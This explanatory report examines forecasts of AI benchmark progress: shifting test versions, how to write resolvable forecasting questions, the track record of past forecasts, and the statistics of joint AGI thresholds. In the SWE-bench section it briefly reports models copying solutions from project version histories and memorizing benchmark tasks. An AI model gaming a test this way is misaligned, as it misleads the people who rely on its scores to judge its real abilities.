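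The same survey's question on RE-Bench did get an answer, but the score covers only five of the seven tasks in the question. That score was 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1. By the survey's estimates, the tasks' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53. The average maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but it could be between 1.54 and 2.03 for five, depending on which two are missing. If the missing tasks were counted as zero, which is the starting code's score, the result would have been 0.81.

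OSWorld changed while the question was open. Its maintainers update it continuously, and a large update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks. About a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so they can change without anyone editing them. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score therefore come from versions of OSWorld that share only part of their content.

On FrontierMath, the evaluator changed. The survey's starting figure of about 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was 18.7%. Epoch AI also supplied the final score of 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated progress, since their median forecast of 40% implied a gain of 16 points and the gain on Epoch AI's measurements was 22. The forecast still came within one point of the final score because the survey's starting figure was higher than Epoch AI's.

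### A benchmark that its maker has disowned

SWE-bench Verified has no official closing date, which complicates open forecasting questions about it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, urged other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Six weeks later, Anthropic published the first score above 90%. That score would have resolved a question about the 90% threshold if the question accepted any developer's figure, but not if it relied on OpenAI's reports.

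OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in July, after five months, because its audit had found broken tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Companies have continued to publish scores on both tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to footnotes in two 2026 launch announcements. OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 mentions evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 says its checks flagged some problems in both benchmarks. Ganhotra wants every score to come with an audit trail and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score on that part. Question writers could then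 name the cleaner score in advance. They can't yet do this for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI published the share of broken tasks without identifying them.

### Writing a question that survives

A question writer could ask when METR will first publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours, or one working month, for a public model. The writer can add more rules to handle changes to the test, but each rule has a drawback.

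If a question names a version of the test, later revisions can't change the answer, but people may stop running that version. METR keeps both versions online, though version 1.0 has no results for models released after November 2025. Version 1.1 can't settle this question because METR considers that version's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A question can instead accept whichever version METR treats as current, but forecasters then have to predict METR's choice of tasks as well as AI progress. The January revision shows that the choice of tasks can make a difference of almost six months.

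The rules should also specify whether corrections count. Accepting the first published figure gives a quick answer but lets a known mistake stand. A one-month wait would have included METR's statistical correction, which came 11 days after it published the result for Claude Opus 4.6. But it would also delay the answer by a month, and some corrections take longer than that.

Naming one evaluator avoids the FrontierMath problem, but that evaluator may test a model late or not at all. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some releases. Its page listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when METR last updated it in May. Dating the crossing by the model's release instead of METR's publication removes the delay for models that METR tests, but doesn't help with models that METR skips.

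A question writer can require results to cover a minimum share of a test's tasks, such as 90%. Under that rule, neither the RE-Bench result nor Anthropic's Cybench result, which covered 35 of 40 tasks, would have counted. Counting missing tasks as failures instead would resolve more questions, but it would tend to make the recorded crossing dates too late.

If a forecasting question names a fallback test, it can still be resolved after its main test disappears. The question's writer also needs to convert the threshold, because 90% on one test is rarely equivalent to 90% on another, and the conversion requires systems that have been scored on both. The fallback can also fail. Anyone who followed OpenAI's advice in February and named SWE-bench Pro as the fallback would have needed a third test by July.

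An arbiter can deal with events that no rule anticipated, such as OpenAI dropping a risk category. But forecasters must then also guess how the arbiter will judge, so the arbiter should publish a few worked examples when the question opens and should have no stake in the result. Voiding the question avoids that judgment but loses a data point, often an informative one. Benchmarks tend to be retired when scores approach the ceiling, so voiding every question on a retired benchmark would discard many of the cases in which AI systems were about to cross the threshold.

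## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Forecasters badly underestimated benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022, but more recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. Of the median forecasts for five benchmarks at the end of 2025, two were almost exactly right, two were too low by 13 and 20 points, and one was 7 points too high. Most resolved forecasts predict a score on a fixed date. The dates forecasters gave or implied for crossing a threshold were off by a couple of months to about five years.

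### A record on the last day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted the best score on each benchmark as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

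The forecasters predicted scores of 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. The actual scores were about 68% and 50.3%, both far out in the upper tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Scores also rose somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark, but somewhat more slowly on the fourth benchmark, a robustness test that measures whether an image classifier still works on images altered to fool it.

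*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, counts the contest among the many times that AI has surprised experts. But the MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model announced on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest would have ended with two underestimates and two overestimates.

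The forecasters' main mistake was to give a sudden jump in scores almost no probability. Few models had a published MATH score, and all the scores were low, so they had no trend to extend. But the best score on LAMBADA, an older test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, had already jumped from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU interval would have included the result, but he doubted that his MATH interval would have. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without the limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

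For the second round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later, the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents this round as another underestimate. A method that scored about ten points higher on MATH didn't count because its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, his forecasts would probably have been too low on both benchmarks.

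The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH result well, but the MMLU result was again far outside their forecast distribution. In July 2022, their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

### The questions from 2019

The results from a larger set of forecasts are less dramatic. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers.

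Across all 69 questions, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain the difference. Some of these measures are only loosely related to AI progress. For example, several questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

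The Metaculus forecasts about AI were not very accurate. Open Philanthropy used a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI forecasts because many of their questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

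About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. Even a perfect forecast can't do so every time, because unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. For example, a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two thirds of the time.

Surprisingly, forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than forecasts less than a year ahead, though this may only mean that the short-range forecasts were poor. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far too optimistic, with the result more often below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

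### Experts against superforecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions) made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Four of these were about AI benchmarks or the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

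| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' average probability was 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but these errors are not independent, because someone who expects slow progress in language models will forecast too little progress on every question.

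The superforecasters' error on MATH came partly from missing a recent result. When they made their first forecasts, around July 2022, Minerva had just scored 50.3%, but they put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts in a later stage. The experts were more likely to know about Minerva in time, so their advantage may have come as much from following the field closely as from better judgment.

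Over the full set of 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports using a crowd's median.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Even the participants' median did not clearly beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result may be weaker support for fitting curves to benchmark scores than it seems. On MATH, extending a trend from scores near 7% would have done at least as badly as the forecasters did.

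### Five benchmarks at the end of 2025

The best recent evidence is the survey of 421 people described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, they predicted values for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years of it. The results come from Epoch AI, which also checked how often the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

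| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
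| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations they gave. Some respondents called the benchmark hard and didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny, but companies published them.

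The starting score also contributed to the error. AI Digest told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding this to 45% instead of 35% gives 72%, so the outdated figure could explain half of the error.

OSWorld had the second-largest error among the benchmarks, at 13 points. The more cautious respondents thought that its tasks required a model to understand what is on a screen, which language models did poorly. But a model can complete many of the tasks by typing commands instead of using the graphical interface. The tasks also changed during the year, which makes the error hard to interpret.

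SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that companies work hard on this benchmark, and that scores rise fast in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers all three arguments broadly right and can't fully explain why the forecast was still too high. Faulty tasks probably don't explain the error, since models had collectively solved 87% of the tasks in Epoch AI's own runs. The error may just reflect the timing of releases, because the next big jump in scores came in April.

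The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for o3 while the survey was open. The median among people who answered before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was right because the mix of early and late respondents happened to balance these errors, so it is not evidence that this group can predict mathematics scores to within a point.

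### Were the intervals wide enough?

On the five benchmarks, the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is almost perfect calibration. The OSWorld figure may be too favorable, because the analysis appeared before Epoch AI raised the final score.

The average covers 684 intervals but only five results, and the results are related because the same few models set the records. If one release in December had been different, several of the percentages could have changed. Fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may be more careful than the rest.

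Still, these results differ greatly from those of Steinhardt's contest, where two of Hypermind's four distributions missed badly in 2021 and one of two did in the second round. The 2025 survey's intervals for revenue were also much too narrow, and only 58% of them contained the result. Respondents judged their own uncertainty better on benchmarks, which have a maximum score, than on revenue, which can keep multiplying.

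### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some of the best-known recent forecasts gave dates that were too early. In August 2025, when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, a commenter on a thread by tdo pointed out that *AI 2027* required 85% by the end of that month. The record was still below 81% at the end of the year. It apparently didn't pass 85% until April 2026, seven months late, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

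The scenario's time horizons were also too long for 2025. Another commenter on the thread read its faster-than-exponential curve as giving an 80% horizon of about four hours at the end of that year. METR's best 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes early in 2026. But by November 2026, the scenario's authors thought that AI was speeding up research more than they had projected for that date, so one can't conclude that the whole scenario is running late.

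Greenblatt (2025) describes a similar disappointment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. He took the faster scenario seriously, but it wasn't his median forecast, so the miss is weak evidence about his calibration. The horizon passed eight hours about half a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

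### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

The survey's 2026 edition can't be scored until the year is over. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts for the end of 2026, and several can already be checked provisionally.

Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by December 31 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours. She explained in March that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had added a little because recent progress looked faster. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure a horizon that long.

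In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier would reach about 35 hours by the end of December. So far, the January forecast looks accurate and the March revision looks far too high. At the same pace, the frontier would reach 100 hours around June 2027.

The March forecast implied that the horizon would double about every three and a half months, from 12 hours in February to 100 in December, which is almost exactly the pace METR later found. But the starting point does not fit METR's later results. Working back from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling gives a horizon of less than five hours for February, below even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Either the 12 hours were a large overestimate, the November suite gives lower figures than the old one, or both are true.

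The comparison is imperfect because METR has changed its tasks twice since January. METR (2026) introduced the first new suite two weeks after Cotra's original forecast. By May, according to METR's results page, that suite was no longer reliable above 16 hours, so it could not be used to check forecasts of 24 or 100 hours. Cotra had expected METR to build new tasks and accepted that they would differ somewhat from the old ones. There are too few models with published horizons on both the old suite and the November one to convert between them.

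The estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to the new suite, the 27-hour estimate would rise to between 35 and 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's January range but still far below 100 hours.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was too low. She expected the record to be 169 at the end of the year, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the usual pace, although Epoch AI's revisions of the scale could account for a point or more of it.

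Cotra also chose ten tasks, five that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of mastering by the end of the year and five that she gave about a 20% chance. Of the easier five, her August review, *hurtling through 2026* (2026), lists the hardest olympiad problem and a Pokémon game as clearly done and writing a simple visual novel as probably done. It was unclear whether AI systems could organize a child's birthday party, and she thought they were likely to make a coherent four-minute video by December.

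Of the five harder milestones, AI systems had arguably reached only publishable mathematics research, since they had found new proofs but perhaps couldn't yet write them up well enough. Nobody had seen an AI system plan a wedding. Cotra estimates that such milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had AI models do some of the scoring, and she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks also makes them easier for AI systems.

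### Do forecasters always underestimate?

Past forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Superforecasters and Hypermind's professionals repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. But the 2025 survey overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts in *AI 2027* were higher than the actual scores, and Steinhardt's contest included a benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. This record doesn't support the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the forecasts organizations rely on consistently underestimate near-term progress.

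Even successful forecasters have been too optimistic about AI progress. In her entry to the 2025 survey, Cotra overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but the result was 40.7%. The researcher still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public statements, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI's advances. The review notes that its sample leans towards optimists, because people who expect something spectacular soon are more likely to publish a prediction.

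Accuracy therefore depends heavily on who makes the forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey had mostly found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and many expected fast progress. Hypermind's 2021 forecasters were generalists. The change from large underestimates to mixed errors could mean that forecasters learned from the earlier surprises, or that a more optimistic group answered. Within the 2025 survey, though, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as the others.

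Forecast errors may also depend on when the forecast was made. The worst underestimates came just before a new method or a better model suddenly raised a score, as Minerva did on MATH. Several of the overestimates came just after such a jump, when people assumed that the next one was close. This happened with FrontierMath after o3, and apparently again with Cotra's revision after Opus 4.6. These are only a few cases, and a forecaster can't know whether another jump is about to happen, but they are a reason to be wary of revising a crossing date by years because of one new model.

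### Benchmark scores and the world outside

On the 2019 questions, benchmark scores came out higher than forecast and the number of research papers came out lower. This fits the common view that AI beats expectations on benchmarks but disappoints in practical use. The 2025 revenue results don't fit that view, because the three companies' combined annualized revenue was almost twice the median forecast, a bigger miss than on any benchmark.

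Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting value. Its $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual $30.4 billion, so they mainly underestimated growth. In contrast, they overestimated the rise in public concern about technology, which barely increased although the median respondent had expected it to more than quadruple.

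Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. Many doubted that a model could give real help to people without expert training. Respondents did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy, where they gave 60% and 65% chances that the ratings would rise, and both did.

Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge how well AI systems do real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score roughly the same on the capabilities index. Naam compares the time horizons in *AI 2027* with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google and finds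 that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 110 times too long. Part of that gap may again come from tasks that were impossible as written.

### From scores to dates

Far more forecasting questions about scores have been resolved than questions about dates. A record score can't fall, so the record on a given day shows whether a threshold had been crossed by then. A score result therefore tests a date forecast, but only for that day.

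The 2025 survey is fairly reassuring about forecasts for thresholds about a year away. Dividing each error by the year's average pace of improvement converts it from points to time. The 20-point error on Cybench is then about five months, the 13-point error on OSWorld is about three, and the errors on RE-Bench and FrontierMath are each less than a month. For SWE-bench Verified, this method gives just over three months, and the record score in fact passed 88% just over three months after the forecast date.

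More distant dates have fared worse. The table includes dates that forecasters gave directly and dates implied by their score forecasts.

| Threshold | Forecast made | Forecast date | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH, Hypermind | 2021 | around June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 2025 survey | around the end of 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 | 3 months too early |
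| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* | April 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 | 7 months too early |
| 169 on the ECI, Cotra | January 2026 | December 2026 | by November 2026 | at least 7 weeks too late |

The two SWE-bench rows amount to a single test, since the same model crossed both thresholds on the same day.

Experts on biological risk were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that most did not expect AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but that AI reached it in early 2025.

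This last case also shows why the record of resolved date forecasts is biased. A score question resolves on a set date, but a date question resolves only once a system crosses the threshold. If experts name 2030 and the crossing comes in 2025, their error is already known, but if it comes in 2035, the full error won't be known until then. Long-range date forecasts that have resolved by now are therefore mostly ones where AI crossed the threshold earlier than predicted, and counting only these makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. The olympiad question has the same problem. A fairer count would include every date forecast whose median has passed, whether or not the crossing has happened.

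Forecasters also change their dates quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The automated coder milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Several new models were reasonable grounds for changing the forecast, but another reason was METR's switch to a new task suite. No benchmark result from 2025 can confirm either date, and a good record of forecasting next year's scores is only weak support for a forecast of when AI will replace a team of engineers.

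## Why do several thresholds take longer to meet together than one?

A joint threshold requires one AI system to meet several thresholds at once, so its date depends on the slowest of them. If AI systems have an even chance of crossing each of three thresholds by the end of 2028, and the three dates are independent, the chance that all three are crossed by then is one in eight. With ten thresholds, the chance is about one in a thousand. Real thresholds aren't independent, because a model that does better on one benchmark tends to do better on most others. But if each date is uncertain by about a year, the correlations between benchmarks suggest that a system would still meet all ten thresholds about ten months later than a typical one of them.

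The delay matters most for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosely defined point at which AI matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Most definitions of AGI require a system to meet several thresholds together, even when they appear to use a single score.

### The latest of the separate dates

If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the dates when systems cross each of *n* thresholds, the joint date is

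*T* = max(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ)

For independent dates, the chances multiply:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*T*₁ ≤ *t*) · … · P(*T*ₙ ≤ *t*)

If several independent thresholds each have a 50% chance of being met by a given date, the chance that all of them are met by then is 1/8 for three thresholds and 1/1,024 for ten. The chance of meeting all ten reaches 50% only at a later date, when each has a 93% chance of having been met.

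Several thresholds are met together only when one system meets them all. This can't happen before the last threshold is first crossed, and it may happen later. Claude models have tended to do better than expected on coding tests and Gemini models on image tests, so the first system to cross a coding threshold and the first to cross an image threshold may come from different companies.

To see what correlation does, suppose that each crossing date follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that every pair of dates has the same correlation *ρ*. Each date can then be split into shared luck and its own luck:

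*T*ᵢ = *μ* + *σ*( √*ρ* · *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *E*ᵢ )

*Z* is the same for every threshold. It could stand for a chip shortage or a better training method. *E*ᵢ affects only threshold *i*, and all these variables are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part moves every date equally, so it makes no difference to which date is the latest. *Z* also averages zero, which leaves

mean delay = *σ* · √(1 − *ρ*) · *c*ₙ

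The constant *c*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten. The same constant determines how much luck raises the top score among ten equally good systems. The table assumes a standard deviation of 12 months.

| Correlation | Mean delay, 3 thresholds | Mean delay, 10 thresholds | Chance of all 3 by the shared median | Chance of all 10 |
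|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 months | 18.5 months | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 8.3 months | 35% | 23% |
| 1 | none | none | 50% | 50% |

The delay is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 removes only a little over half of it. Removing nine tenths would take a correlation of 0.99.

The formula assumes that all the thresholds have the same expected date. If one is expected clearly later than the rest, it nearly determines the joint date. For two independent thresholds, each with a standard deviation of 12 months, needing both adds almost seven months if their expected dates are the same. If one is expected two years before the other, needing both adds less than three weeks to the later expected date. A forecaster should therefore count only the thresholds expected close to the last one.

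Real crossing dates also have a longer tail of late dates than a normal distribution, and some thresholds may be unreachable because faulty tasks keep the highest achievable score below them. If each of ten thresholds independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable, there is about a 40% chance that no system will ever meet all ten.

### How closely do benchmarks move together?

One principal component, the kind of weighted sum used in two-step forecasts, accounts for about 80% of the variation in earlier benchmark scores. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *ρ*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k* of the variation, so with five benchmarks a share of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, not 0.8.

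Krakauer followed this common factor over time on four benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Share of the common factor | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

If the standard deviation is 12 months, a fall in the correlation from 0.90 to 0.43 would raise the delay for ten thresholds from about 6 months to 14. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models separate the ability to search deeply for an answer from the ability to recall widely, but acknowledges that the last row covers only four models, too few to confirm a second factor. Some of these tests were also nearly saturated by then, which lowers correlations because the scores hardly differ.

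Part of the correlation arises because newer models beat older ones on everything. A forecaster's separate dates already include that improvement, so the delay shrinks only if a surprise on one test tends to come with a surprise on the others. Krakauer checks for this by removing each benchmark's straight-line trend over time. On five benchmarks and 19 models, this lowers the common factor's share from 90% to 77% and leaves a mean correlation of 0.71. That gives a delay of about 5.5 months for three thresholds and 10 months for ten. The true delay could be longer, because the 19 models include weak ones such as Llama 2 70B Chat. Differences between weak and strong models raise the correlation, but only frontier models matter for a crossing date.

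Krakauer also removes the common factor and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is almost no evidence that models trade one skill for another, because removing the common factor from five equally correlated benchmarks forces the average to −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science are still positively correlated (+0.59), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science are negatively correlated (−0.80).

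Nobody can calculate a correlation for a skill that has no test or on which every model scores zero. Tested skills tend to be ones where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and is hard to apply where success is ill-defined. Skills that improve through the same training method should improve together, but the ability to choose a research direction may not improve with them.

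### Ten domains and one zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides mental ability into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

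| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

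Long-term memory storage means learning from new experience and keeping what was learned, such as a user's corrections or the plot of a story. Neither model keeps anything between sessions, though an outside tool can supply earlier information again. Developers get around this by putting huge amounts of text into the model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

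The total looks like an average in which a strength can make up for a weakness, but near the top it can't. If nine domains have full marks, they supply 90 points, so a total of 95 still needs 5 out of 10 from the last domain. In general, an average of *q* over *k* equally weighted domains requires each domain to score at least

1 − *k*(1 − *q*)

With ten domains, the lowest score a system can have in any one domain is 90% if its average is 99%, and 50% if its average is 95%. If its average is 90%, the lowest possible score is zero, so a system could reach 90 points with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing every domain's score alongside the total.

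Extrapolating only the total score hides the domains that aren't improving. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between the two models' releases. At that pace, it would gain the 38 points it needs to reach 95 by about September 2028. But three of the domains (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) didn't improve at all. If they stayed where they are and the other seven reached full marks, the total would stop at 77, so the straight-line forecast assumes gains in domains that haven't shown any. Both extrapolations are weak because they use only two models, and the scoring is coarse enough to miss real progress.

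Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting gives a system 9 points for scoring 90% on speed even if it can't remember anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to others that penalize low scores more heavily. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores, so a single zero should make the result zero. GPT-5's scores on four parts of working memory are 100, 50, 25 and 0, with an ordinary average of 43.8 and a published geometric mean of 1.9. The 1.9 is consistent with replacing the zero with 0.0001, while replacing it with 1 would give about 19. The geometric mean reflects bottlenecks, but it makes a poor scale for forecasting because the arbitrary choice of replacement for zero can change it tenfold.

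### A date for 95%

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines how large an advance is needed in each domain where GPT-5 loses many points. It distinguishes between ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Khoja also worked on the definition, so this isn't an outside assessment.

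Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary work to be enough in almost every area. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5, compared with a human average of 88.9%. On a test of navigating a remembered space, they rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. Top models score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text, so Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' remaining problems with reasoning are mostly problems with visual perception. GPT-5 answers more than 30% of the questions falsely on a test of obscure facts, but Claude models do so far less often, which suggests that developers know how to improve this. The evidence is weaker for intuitive physics, where the best models could barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically possible.

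They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, probably a standard one. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The article gives no probabilities for the separate domains, but its joint forecast of 50% by the end of 2028 limits what they can be. Suppose each of the six weak domains other than memory storage has a 95% chance of being ready by then. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 74%, and memory storage needs a 68% chance for the joint probability to reach 50%. If the six succeed or fail together, memory storage needs only 53%. The forecast therefore implies that the memory breakthrough is somewhat more likely than not by 2028, and that the other domains are very likely to be ready. Progress on a vision test supports the confidence in the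 other domains but is little evidence that the memory breakthrough will happen.

The website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official score for a newer model to check this against. AI systems have since largely overcome one of the barriers they named. They counted the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup. That could add at most three points to GPT-5's total.

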